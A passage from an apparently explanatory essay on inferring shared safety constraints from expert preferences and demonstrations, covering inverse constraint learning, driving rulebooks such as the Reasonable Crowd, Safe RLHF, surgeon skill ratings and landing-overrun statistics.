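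The experiments did not meet the theorem's condition either. Lin and Brown set K to 10 because larger penalties interfered with training. A 16-step recording of the ball among hazards could earn up to 16 points for its goal, so a simulated annotator might prefer one with a violation. The low costs suggest that the method can tolerate some exceptions to the consensus.

A small language test gave similar results. An agent chose between two answers to a request to talk about a pet. The answers concerned birds, dogs or cats, and some included a harmful statement. Two simulated users supplied 5,000 judgments, 80% of them from one user. The users ranked the three animals in opposite orders, but both always rejected harmful answers. The agent then had to follow two new rankings. When trained on the task reward alone, it chose a harmful answer in 24% of the tests, about as often as an agent indifferent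 to harm would, since half the tests included one harmful answer. The skill-based agent never chose a harmful answer and followed the new ranking 75% of the time. A perfectly safe agent could hardly do better, because the higher-ranked answer was harmful in about a quarter of the tests.

Lin and Brown wrote the same safety penalty into every formula that produced labels. Their experiments are good evidence that the method can find a shared safety rule when one exists, but they don't test whether real experts share one, which Lin and Brown call an open empirical question.

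### Inferring rules from what experts avoid

Other researchers look for shared constraints in demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a limit that applies whatever the task. For example, a car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. This approach, called inverse constraint learning, infers constraints from the opportunities that experts passed up. If a shortcut would have saved time and no expert took it, the shortcut may violate a constraint.

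Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend in your kitchen, who shouldn't break your plates whether you asked for toast or clean dishes. Their method assumes that the engineer knows the reward for each task. It repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train an agent to earn as much reward as it can without breaking the current constraint.
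2. Choose a new constraint that penalizes these agents as much as possible compared with the experts.

If the agents pass through a wall that all the experts walked around, the new constraint will forbid the wall.

A constraint learned from only one task may forbid everything the expert happened not to do. Kim and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze with ten tasks, where a constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls. What experts all avoid is therefore more informative when their tasks differ enough to take them everywhere else.

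Even varied demonstrations are rarely enough to identify the constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying it that requires, among other things, a distinct expert policy for every combination of state and action. A grid with 25 squares and five possible moves would need 125 policies. They consider full identification too strong a goal and instead prove that, with enough tasks, an agent can be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind.

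Assuming that every expert's reward is known is also a strong requirement, since the rewards are usually what an engineer wants to learn. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, by Lindner, Chen and colleagues, removes this requirement. But according to Kim and colleagues, the resulting agent can only blend behaviors the experts have already shown, so it may do badly on a new task.

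Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer personal preferences and shared constraints together. Their algorithm uses EM to sort unlabeled demonstrations into groups. It then forbids unvisited places whose removal makes the observed routes noticeably more probable. In a test on a small grid, one type of expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm found the water from 20 routes, but it also forbade some harmless squares that neither type had visited. Over 50 runs, an average of about 13% of the squares it forbade were harmless, compared with 14% when it treated all the experts as one group, so modeling their tastes separately barely improved the constraint.

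### When experts disagree about safety

All of these methods assume that experts agree about what is safe, and they have trouble if experts don't. The three psychiatrists who rated answers to suicidal messages persistently disagreed about harm as well as tone.

Lin and Brown discuss two weaker kinds of consensus that may survive such disagreement. In the first, some unsafe steps are worse than others, and experts may accept minor hazards for the sake of their own goals but all reject the gravest ones. In the second, experts agree on how hazardous each step is but differ in how much total hazard they tolerate, so they all reject any total above the most permissive expert's limit.

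Treating safety as what all experts share preserves a consensus, but a very lenient one. In the invented reward trees, pilot A's limit is 100 meters of remaining runway and pilot B's is 300. The shared limit is therefore 100, and B's extra caution counts as a personal preference. Adding pilots can relax the limit but never tighten it, so one reckless annotator could set it for everyone.

Combining skills can exceed even the lenient limit. Suppose one skill carries one unit of risk in the first half of a drive, and another carries one unit in the second half. An agent that switches skills halfway could take on both units, although no annotator would accept more than one. Lin and Brown suggest making the agent keep each skill for longer, which reduces this problem but leaves the agent less freedom to solve new tasks.

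Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, do not assume that all experts share one constraint. Their algorithm groups demonstrations by their common states and actions, infers a separate constraint for each group, trains an agent under each constraint, and repeats. They tested it on two types of simulated robots that had to avoid opposite ends of a track. In the half-cheetah environment, neither type's agent ever broke its constraint, whereas a single shared constraint led to violation rates of 100% for one type and 50% for the other. The swimmer environment was harder, and the new algorithm's agents still broke their constraints in 55% and 28% of runs.

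In a highway simulation built from recorded traffic, Qiao and colleagues used one group of cars that kept at least 20 meters from other cars and another that kept at least 40. The agent trained on the first group stayed beyond 20 meters, and the one trained on the second mostly stayed beyond 40. Separate constraints make sense if the groups are cars and trucks, which need different gaps. But if both groups are similar cars, somebody still has to decide which gap is safe. At 100 km/h, 20 meters is only about 0.7 seconds, which the researchers who photographed freeway traffic would have counted as risk-taking.

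### Habits that everyone shares

Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, pilots who all fly from long, dry runways may all reject firm landings, and an engineer who treats every shared preference as a safety requirement would then forbid firm landings.

The best reply is to recruit experts who have less in common, for the same reason that ten tasks revealed the maze better than one. Inverse constraint learning also gives more weight to avoidance when experts give something up for it, and people may be less willing to do that out of habit. For example, a driver who takes a long detour around an empty field probably has a reason other than habit.

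Neither point is decisive. Professional pride can make people give something up to keep a habit, and the false alarms in the grid test came from experts with different goals. Still, forbidding a harmless action usually makes an agent less capable without making it less safe. The mistake becomes dangerous when the forbidden action is the safest one available, as a firm landing may be on a short, wet runway.

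### Hazards that nobody sees

If no expert recognizes a hazard, such as poor tire grip on some wet runways, none of them will penalize it, and no method can recover it from their judgments.

A defender of the approach could answer that an agent restricted to familiar behavior also avoids some hazards that the experts don't know about. Crews that never use a particular runway avoid its dangers without having to understand them. On this view, forbidding the harmless squares, as the algorithm of Shah and colleagues did, was a reasonable precaution, since no expert had shown that they were safe.

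This protection disappears when experts regularly do something dangerous and usually get away with it, like the crews who ignore the oxygen-mask rule.

Copying what experts avoid can also fail when the agent's abilities differ from theirs. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) use the example of a driver who avoids trees in a forest. They prove that inverse constraint learning recovers every state from which the driver could no longer avoid hitting a tree, such as being too close at too high a speed, rather than the positions of the trees.

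That set of states depends on the vehicle. At 20 meters per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 meters to stop, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. The experts' rule was correct only for their own cars, which had the stronger brakes. A car with the weaker brakes that followed the same rule could drive to within 30 meters of a tree at that speed, too close to stop.

### More than one way to divide a reward

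Even when experts agree about safety and are right, their judgments don't determine which part of the reward is shared. An engineer can add anything to the shared part and subtract it from everybody's personal part without changing a single predicted judgment. Take pilot A's reward of 3 × smoothness + 1 × margin and pilot B's of 1 × smoothness + 3 × margin. Here are two ways to divide them:

| Shared part | Pilot A's personal part | Pilot B's personal part |
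|---|---|---|
| smoothness + margin | 2 × smoothness | 2 × margin |
| 3 × margin | 3 × smoothness − 2 × margin | smoothness |

Both rows give each pilot the same total reward, so they fit the data equally well. If safety is whatever the pilots share, smoothness is part of safety in the first row but not in the second. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the division isn't unique. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes the same difficulty for demonstrations, where many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behavior. It concludes that engineers need a way to specify which ones they prefer.

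One such way is to require the shared part to be a large penalty, which rules out both rows of the table. Something can then count as unsafe only if every expert refuses it, whatever else is at stake. However, experts might refuse something because it is illegal or unprofessional rather than unsafe, and their judgments would look the same.

Lin and Brown avoid the problem in practice by never calculating what the annotators share. Their agent reuses whole skills, so it picks up any habits the annotators had in common along with the safety rules.

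A more direct solution is to ask about safety separately. In the six environments, agents that learned from judgments about safety alone were as safe as the oracle and earned slightly more task reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes collecting a safe-or-unsafe label for each recording in addition to the pairwise judgments. These labels separate safety from taste, but experts with different thresholds for safety will label the same recording differently.

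### Where agreement is most likely

The assumption that experts agree about safety is most plausible in professions where failure is obvious, quick and terrible for everyone involved, and where people train under common rules to prevent it. Air traffic control is a good candidate, because controllers who disagree about whether one aircraft should pass in front of another or behind it still aim to keep the two apart. Driving and flying also qualify when the danger is an immediate collision, as do parts of surgery, since no surgeon wants to cut a major artery by accident.

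Experts are much less likely to agree on whether to operate at all, or on how to answer a suicidal person. In those cases, the harm may come later or never, and they may not learn whether their choice caused it.

Even in aviation, experts can agree that an outcome is terrible but disagree about what might cause it. Pilots A and B would both reject a recording that ended with the aircraft off the runway, but they disagree about landings that stopped in time but used up much of the margin. An engineer is also least likely to need annotators for outcomes everyone agrees on, because a rule against leaving the runway is easy to write.

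An engineer can test how far the agreement extends before relying on it. A simulator could produce landings with the same touchdown that leave 50, 150, 250 and 350 meters of runway, and one that runs off the end. Every pilot would compare each of these with an ordinary landing more than once. If the pilots disagree even about the overrun, the assumption has failed or somebody has misread the question. If they agree about the overrun and the 50-meter landing but disagree about the 150-meter one, the consensus ends somewhere between 50 and 150 meters, and the engineer can't use it to decide whether 150 is safe.

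## Using rules and stated reasons to classify a disagreement

If pilots disagree about a landing that leaves 150 meters of runway, asking them to compare it again will mostly confirm that they disagree. An engineer could learn more by recording why the pilots preferred or rejected each landing, for example by noting which rules it broke, asking about safety separately, or asking the pilots for their reasons.

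### How a rulebook ranks two options

A rulebook is a set of written rules with a priority order. Each rule has a violation score, which is zero when a behavior follows the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, used a rulebook to compare pairs of drives through the same traffic:

1. Find the highest-priority rule that each drive breaks.
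2. If one of these rules ranks lower than the other, prefer the drive that breaks the lower one. A drive that breaks no rules beats one that does.
3. If both drives break the same rule, prefer the one with the lower violation score.
4. If the priority order doesn't rank the two rules, or if neither drive breaks any, call the drives incomparable.

It makes sense to leave two rules unranked when the choice between them shouldn't matter, such as whether to pass slightly too close to a car on the left or to one on the right.

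Here is an invented rulebook for the two pilots' landings.

| Rule, highest priority first | Smooth, long landing | Firm landing on the aim point |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before the end of the runway | Dry runway: followed. Wet runway: broken by 220 m | Followed on both |
| Touch down within 300 m of the aim point | Broken by 200 m on both | Followed on both |
| Touch down gently | Followed on both | Broken on both |

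The firm landing ranks higher on both runways, because of the stopping rule on the short wet one and the touchdown-point rule on the long dry one. An engineer could sort disagreements by which rule determines the ranking, treating those that depend on the stopping rule as safety-relevant and the others as possible differences of style. The weakness is that a priority order doesn't account for the amount of harm, so a trivial violation of an important rule counts for more than a gross violation of a lesser one.

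### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes. They recruited 65 non-professional drivers online who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test of easy comparisons. These annotators compared 1,682 pairs of drives and picked the more reasonable drive in each, giving 40,560 judgments, or about 24 per pair. Specialists had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. Its top rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and its second was to avoid hitting other vehicles.

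The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each drive and checked whether the rulebook ranked the higher-scoring drive in each pair above the other. The rulebook could not compare 118 pairs. Its ranking matched the scores on 78.9% of the rest, while the median annotator agreed with the pooled ranking 84.1% of the time.

The researchers added a small decision tree, trained on the votes, to cover the incomparable pairs. The table shows how often the combination agreed with the pooled ranking.

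| How the votes split | Pairs | Agreement with the pooled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 or closer | 180 | 57% |
| Up to 70:30 | 146 | 66% |
| Up to 80:20 | 325 | 72% |
| Up to 90:10 | 268 | 75% |
| More one-sided | 763 | 87% |

The low figure in the first row is weak evidence against the rulebook, because the ranking the rulebook had to match could have been reversed if a few votes had been different.

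### Do close votes mean that little is at stake?

Four of the pairs that Helou and colleagues describe suggest that people also split when an important rule is involved, so it would be unsafe for an engineer to treat a close vote as a sign that the disagreement is about style.

| What the drives traded off | Votes |
|---|---|
| Passing too close to a vehicle on the left or on the right | 11 to 3 |
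| Hitting a vehicle or hitting a pedestrian | 29 to 5 for hitting the vehicle |
| Two ways of driving where a pedestrian is on a crosswalk | 13 to 7 |
| Straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passing far too close to a vehicle | 14 to 0 for straying |

The pair about left and right clearance fits the idea, since the rulebook did not rank those two rules against each other. But five of 34 people disagreed even about which collision was worse. Some may have missed the collision because the simulator's videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit anything. If so, they lacked information, and a clearer video might have changed their answers.

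The crosswalk pair, which had the closest vote of the four, concerned whether a car gives way to a pedestrian. The rulebook had no rule about this, so classifying the disagreement by the deciding rule would have attributed it to a different issue. In the last pair, staying off the wrong side of the road ranked above clearance in the rulebook, so the higher-ranked drive was the one all 14 people rejected. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a high-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

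Four pairs chosen as illustrations can't show what usually happens. But the data set is public, and about 14% of its pairs include a collision, so anyone could count how the votes split under each deciding rule.

The collision pair also shows the benefit of a priority order. The researchers trained several other models on the same 14 violation scores, and the best, a random forest, matched the pooled ranking 82.3% of the time. Yet in this pair, both the random forest and a simpler statistical model ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option. The rulebook cannot produce that error because nothing can outweigh its top rule.

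### When the priorities depend on the scene

No single priority order suits every situation. An ambulance may have to drive against the traffic, and a car with weak brakes needs larger gaps. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 driving rules into seven groups, so that people can reorder a few groups instead of ranking every pair of rules.

They tested this on the Reasonable Crowd data using five of the groups. With one order for every scene, their rulebook matched the annotators' choices on about 81% of pairs. They then looked for the best order in each scene, always keeping the most safety-critical group on top, which raised the match to 85–86%. Part of this gain may be luck. The other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scene has only about 18 pairs, so the best order will look better than it is unless the researchers test it on other pairs.

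In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order favored changing lanes to keep more distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, so the adjusted order put predictable driving above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotators excused the car because the pedestrians had caused the problem. But blame is a poor guide to expected harm, since a car can injure a careless pedestrian as easily as a careful one. The annotators could also have thought that a sudden lane change was more dangerous, which is a claim about risk that could be checked.

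The wording of the rules can also affect which rule decides a comparison. When Chang and colleagues changed how they classified nearby vehicles as ahead, left or right, the preferred drive changed in 23 pairs, but the deciding rule changed in 251. Many of these changes may have replaced one clearance rule with another, which would not affect whether a disagreement counts as safety-relevant. Still, an engineer who sorts disagreements by the deciding rule should repeat the sorting with other reasonable wordings.

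### Removing the ambiguous pairs

Skilled drivers break some rules much more often than others. In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained human operators scored 1.00 out of 1 for avoiding collisions on a standard rule-based measure, but only 0.87 to 0.90 for keeping to their lane and 0.87 to 0.88 for making progress. The lane rule penalizes a car that stays more than half a meter from the center of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is passing a stopped vehicle.

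Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of paths, each containing the human driver's path and one from a computer-generated set. The main author labeled all 1,166 test pairs, choosing the human's path in 91.7% of pairs that involved a tradeoff between lane keeping and progress, and in 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between annotators, so it is unknown which of these choices other experts would dispute.

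The DriveCritic dataset already excluded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on DriveCritic, reviewed the remaining pairs by hand and cut the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597. In a typical removed pair, both paths were safe and about equally good, such as creeping forward and staying still. Sun and colleagues argue that forcing a choice between such paths adds noise.

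That is close to the definition of a stylistic disagreement, and removing such pairs makes sense if the paths are equally safe. But judging by the published numbers, the filter may have removed the judgments that favored going slower and kept those that favored going faster. It removed 304 test pairs, exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the human's slower path. The rule-based score, which always favors the faster path in progress-only pairs, matched about 483 labels before the filtering and about 487 after it, so it had matched almost none of the removed labels.

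This could be a coincidence, and slower driving is not always safer. But an engineer who removes ambiguous pairs should check whether the discarded judgments mostly favor the same kind of behavior.

DriveJudge scores drives. A vision-language model decides which of seven rules apply to the scene, and ordinary code then calculates the scores. The training data include 33,577 two-second clips, each with a human verdict on whether the driving was reasonable. If people called a clip reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the training labels mark that rule as irrelevant to the scene.

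This works well for a car that leaves its lane to pass a stopped truck, but the same formula covers the rules about collisions and time to collision. If an annotator overlooks a dangerously short gap, the label marks the rule that would have caught it as one the model should switch off. The model's instructions state that these two rules always matter, which may limit the damage.

### What a total score hides

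*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters at the self-driving company Waymo judge driving in rare and difficult situations. The raters choose three possible paths for the next five seconds and score each one. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

A path scores 8 if it has one safety fault or two minor faults, so two raters can give the same score while disagreeing about safety. For example, one may deduct 2 points for a near miss while the other deducts 1 for braking and 1 for hesitation. An 8 is also well above 6, the lowest score that Waymo treats as safe and feasible. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, which should help separate the worst paths from the rest.

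Song and colleagues complain that nobody can tell what distinguishes a score of 7 from an 8. Xu and colleagues' list of deductions helps, but an engineer needs the separate deductions as well as the total to know what raters disagreed about.

Waymo's scoring method allows for differences in style. A new path gets the score of whichever rated path it matches best. For a car that starts at about 40 km/h or more, a full match means being within 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 meters sideways and 7.2 meters lengthwise after five. The score falls steeply outside those limits. The final score is the average of the scores at the two times and is never below 4.

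One driver passes the stalled truck three meters to the left, and another passes it three meters to the right. If raters give both paths a 10, a car can follow either and score 10. A path through the middle is three meters from both, so it would score 0.1 at three seconds and 2.2 at five, but the minimum raises its score to 4. Unlike averaging the two drivers' rewards, this method doesn't favor hitting the truck.

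But a harmless path that no rater chose may also score 4. The lengthwise allowance is a more serious problem. If the best path stops three meters short of a pedestrian, a path that goes seven meters farther would hit the pedestrian but could still get full marks at the five-second check.

### Asking about safety separately

In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgments about how helpful and how harmful a chatbot's answers are. It fits one model to each kind of judgment, then trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping predicted harm under a limit.

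Pilots could similarly say which landing is better and, separately, which is more dangerous. Their answers about danger help explain a disagreement over which is better.

| Which landing is more dangerous? | Which is better? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots see no difference | They disagree | Style |
| They disagree | They disagree | Different risk estimates or information |
| Both say the long one | They disagree | Different risk tolerance |

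The explanations are only likely, because both pilots may have missed a hazard and they may disagree about how much more dangerous the long landing is.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested how much a preference reveals about safety on its own. Clinicians compared pairs of answers that AI models had given to medical questions. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician also rated both answers on several criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. Ratings of harmlessness were available for nearly all of them:

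| The preferred answer's rating for harmlessness | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% |
| The same | 42.0% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, because in 46.0% of cases the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other. In most of those cases, the two answers were rated equally harmless. When the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93% of the time. But a clinician's preference alone doesn't show whether they saw a difference in safety, which an engineer needs to know to separate stylistic disagreement from safety-relevant disagreement.

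Some ties are not matters of style, because two answers can be equally dangerous or differ by too little to show on a five-point scale. The 93% may also be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

The researchers also compared how well two sets of features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551. Using all the features together raised the score only to 0.731, so the two sets overlap a great deal. Completeness can also affect safety, because an incomplete medical answer may leave out a warning sign.

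As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse a preference if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Clinicians contradicted themselves in this way on 4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy, so the correction changes at most about 6% of the labels. It leaves the ties unchanged, so they still enter the model as ordinary preferences.

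### Letting the gravest reason set the label

A stated reason can also determine how strongly a judgment affects the reward. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried this in a car-racing video game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. The annotator picks the better of two clips and names the most serious reason for the choice, which alone sets the label's weight. The reason may be a crash with another car, a pothole, driving on grass or something unrelated to safety.

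In a simpler version with one kind of danger, the annotator first says whether each clip is safe and gives a preference only if both are. A safe clip gets a label of 1 when paired with an unsafe one. If both clips are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75. If both are unsafe, the label is 0.5, the same as for a tie.

These labels replace the vote share in the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 1, a score difference of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, best fits a label of 0.75. No finite difference best fits a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, and a safety reason can therefore move them much farther than a preference for speed can.

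After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It also drove more cautiously and scored lower in the game than the best of those cars. The safety questions added only about half a second per comparison.

The method depended heavily on correct answers about safety. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still mostly stayed off the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked at error rates up to 10% but failed above 15%. Expert users in the interface study erred almost that often, though on all kinds of comparisons. The annotators for the driving game were not professional drivers, and mistakes in the game only lowered the score.

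The simpler version also treats any two unsafe clips as equal, so a landing that overruns by 10 meters would count as no better than one that overruns by 200.

Weighting labels by the annotators' reasons makes a safety warning count for more, but a large enough majority with a stylistic preference can still outvote it. Suppose pilot B rejects the long landing because of the stopping distance, which gives the firm landing a label of 1. Pilot A prefers the long landing for comfort, which gives the firm one a label of 0.25. Their average is 0.625, so the firm landing wins. With two pilots holding A's view instead of one, the average falls to 0.5, which is a tie, and with nine it falls to 0.325, so the long landing wins.

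The engineer could instead use the most serious reason any annotator gives to set the label for the whole group. That would protect B but also give every annotator a veto, so the engineer would have to check each reason before letting it override everyone else.

### Learning the priority order

Both rulebooks and weighted reasons require someone to decide which concerns come first. Chang and colleagues adjust that order with an algorithm that starts from a default and repeatedly swaps two groups of rules when the swap brings the rulebook closer to the annotators' preferences. In their test, it needed only two rounds to match the result of trying every order.

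In 2022, Alihan Hüyük, William Zame and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed inferring both an expert's objectives and their order of importance from the expert's preferences. In their model, a less important objective matters only when the expert is indifferent between the options on every more important one. This method could separate a pilot's concern about stopping distance from a taste for smoothness, and it wouldn't need a written rulebook.

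Treating small differences as ties has an awkward consequence. Suppose a pilot ignores differences of up to 100 meters in remaining runway and then chooses the smoother landing.

| Landing | Runway left | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 m | Low |
| 2 | 270 m | Medium |
| 3 | 190 m | High |

The pilot prefers landing 2 to landing 1 and landing 3 to landing 2, because each leaves only 80 meters less runway than the one before. But the pilot also prefers landing 1 to landing 3, which leaves 160 meters less. No single reward can represent these preferences, and an agent that improved its landings in small steps could use up the whole margin. A fixed limit, such as always leaving 300 meters, avoids this cycle. The pilots would then have to agree on the limit, which is what A and B were arguing about.

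A learned order also reflects which rules the annotators put first, and those may not be the rules that prevent the most harm. Chang and colleagues guard against this by fixing the safety-critical group at the top, so people still have to decide which rules belong in that group.

### What experts can't put into words

One objection to relying on rules and stated reasons is that experts can't put much of their knowledge into words. The racing game's system gives the lower weight to a preference without a safety reason, so if a pilot sensed a danger but couldn't name it, the system would treat the preference as a matter of taste.

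Annotators' judgments can reveal a missing rule. Helou and colleagues realized they needed rules about crosswalks and comfort by examining the data, not by asking the annotators to write a better rulebook. They also found that one of their rules about distance from pedestrians was probably too strict, because all 14 annotators ignored a violation of it. Pairs on which experts agree with each other but not with the rulebook are a good place to look for missing rules. These are harder to find if the simulator never varies what the experts are noticing.

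A yes-or-no question about safety is also easier for an expert to answer than a request for reasons. A pilot can say that a landing is unsafe without knowing why, and the engineer can take that answer fully seriously while investigating. The form should include an option such as "unsafe, but I can't explain it," so that nobody has to invent a reason. Sun and colleagues asked for a short written justification with every verdict, which can help an engineer find new rules but may also encourage experts to invent plausible reasons.

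The objection is still strongest when only pilot B senses a hazard and no rule covers it. Then B's unexplained answer that the landing is unsafe may be the only sign that somebody should check.

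## Checking against outcomes and acting under remaining doubt

To check pilot B's unexplained warning, an engineer needs evidence other than annotators' opinions. The ideal test would assign the two landings at random to many flights on the same runway and count the overruns. Nobody will do that with passengers aboard, so the engineer must rely on records of what happened when people chose for themselves. Some of the most useful records come from surgery, because surgeons have rated videos of each other's operations and registries record how the patients did.

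### Ratings of surgeons and results for patients

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The 20 surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with risk-adjusted results from a registry of 10,343 patients.

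| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Second operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |

So experts watching a single recording can see something connected with harm. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and deaths were rare. If each group of five had treated a quarter of the patients, the death rates would mean about seven deaths versus one.

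The ratings do not seem to predict complications in other operations. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) studied 20 surgeons whose skill had been rated on gastric bypass and compared their complication rates in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes part of the stomach. The rates were 5.7% for surgeons with ratings in the top quarter, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter.

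Ratings of the sleeve operation itself were only partly related to outcomes. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, found no correlation between 25 surgeons' ratings and their overall complication rates, but patients of the top-rated quarter had less bleeding (0.85% against 1.27%) and fewer second operations (0.24% against 0.92%). However, 83% of the top quarter and none of the bottom quarter reinforced the line of staples, so reinforcement rather than skill may explain part of the difference.

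A 2022 review, *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes*, found that higher-rated performance was associated with fewer complications in six of seven studies. It judged five of the eight studies of short-term results to be at high risk of bias. Long-term results were mixed, although *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) describes one study in which patients of higher-rated surgeons survived longer.

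This is good evidence that the average of many raters' scores predicts results. It doesn't show who is right when two raters disagree, because Birkmeyer and colleagues averaged the scores before comparing them with results. An engineer with similar data could check each annotator separately. If B's ratings of flights predicted overruns and A's did not, B's opinion on overrun risk would deserve more weight.

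### Hospitals and hard cases

Comparing experts by their raw results can mislead because they work in different places. *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery* (Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 30,610 Dutch patients, 144 surgeons and 19 hospitals. Depending on the outcome, hospitals accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation the model could explain, and surgeons for 3% to 28%. Most of the total variation remained unexplained. For severe complications, surgeons accounted for 1.2% of the total variation and hospitals for 2.7%.

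Even a share of 1.2% implies that a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average has about 22% higher odds of a severe complication. Birkmeyer and colleagues found a much larger gap between their top and bottom quarters of surgeons, though some of that gap may reflect the hospitals where the surgeons worked. Dutch guidelines also require each hospital to perform at least 200 of these operations a year, which may have narrowed the differences between surgeons.

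Difficult cases can even reverse a comparison. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) studied ten surgeons who removed kidney tumors. For each extra point in a surgeon's rating, the share of operations that left cancer at the cut edge was 8.2 percentage points lower, but the share in which the surgeon clamped the kidney's blood supply for more than 30 minutes was 9.4 points higher. An engineer who measured harm by clamping time alone would conclude that the best surgeons did the most harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons get the hardest cases, although they had already adjusted for tumor size and complexity.

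The same mistake could lead us to misjudge Pilot B. B flies from short, wet runways, so B's airline might have more overruns than A's even if B's technique is safer.

### Long landings and overruns

Aviation has direct evidence on the feature that A and B dispute. *Running out of runway* (van Es, 2005) compares 400 landing overruns from 1970 to 2004 with an estimated 796 million landings.

| | Landings | Overruns | Overruns per million landings |
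|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown far beyond the start of the runway | 15.9 million | 211 | 13.3 |
| Other landings | 780.1 million | 189 | 0.24 |

Long landings were therefore about 55 times as likely to end in an overrun. The figure is rough because van Es had to estimate the number of uneventful long landings from a few operators' flight data. If 10% of landings were long instead of 2%, the ratio would fall to about 10. Some of the danger came from other faults, since 79 of the 211 long landings were also too fast.

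The ratio is an average over runways of all lengths, so it supports B's concern about distance in general but doesn't show that A's landing on the long dry runway was dangerous.

A smooth landing on a wet runway can be dangerous. On many aircraft, the panels that press the weight onto the wheels after landing rise automatically once the wheels start to spin. If the touchdown is too smooth, the wheels may spin up late, which delays the panels. In 1972, a jet landed smoothly at Port Harcourt in Nigeria, about 1,000 meters down a flooded runway and 20 knots too fast. The tires hydroplaned, the panels stayed down, and the aircraft stopped about 230 meters past the end of the runway. An engineer who had classed smoothness as a matter of comfort and only distance as a matter of safety would have missed part of this hazard.

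### How many landings it takes

Most airlines would be unable to detect even a 55-fold difference in overrun risk. An airline with 100,000 landings a year, 2% of them long, would expect one overrun from a long landing about every 38 years and one from all its other landings about every 42 years. Van Es could detect the difference only by starting from accidents worldwide and working backward.

A clean record also proves less than people may expect. If each landing has a probability p of an overrun, the chance of seeing none in n landings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

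p ≈ 3 / n

After 30,000 landings without an overrun, the overrun rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the threshold used earlier for a material difference, would take 30 million landings without an overrun.

Comparing two methods takes even more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of landings needed for each method is roughly

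n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

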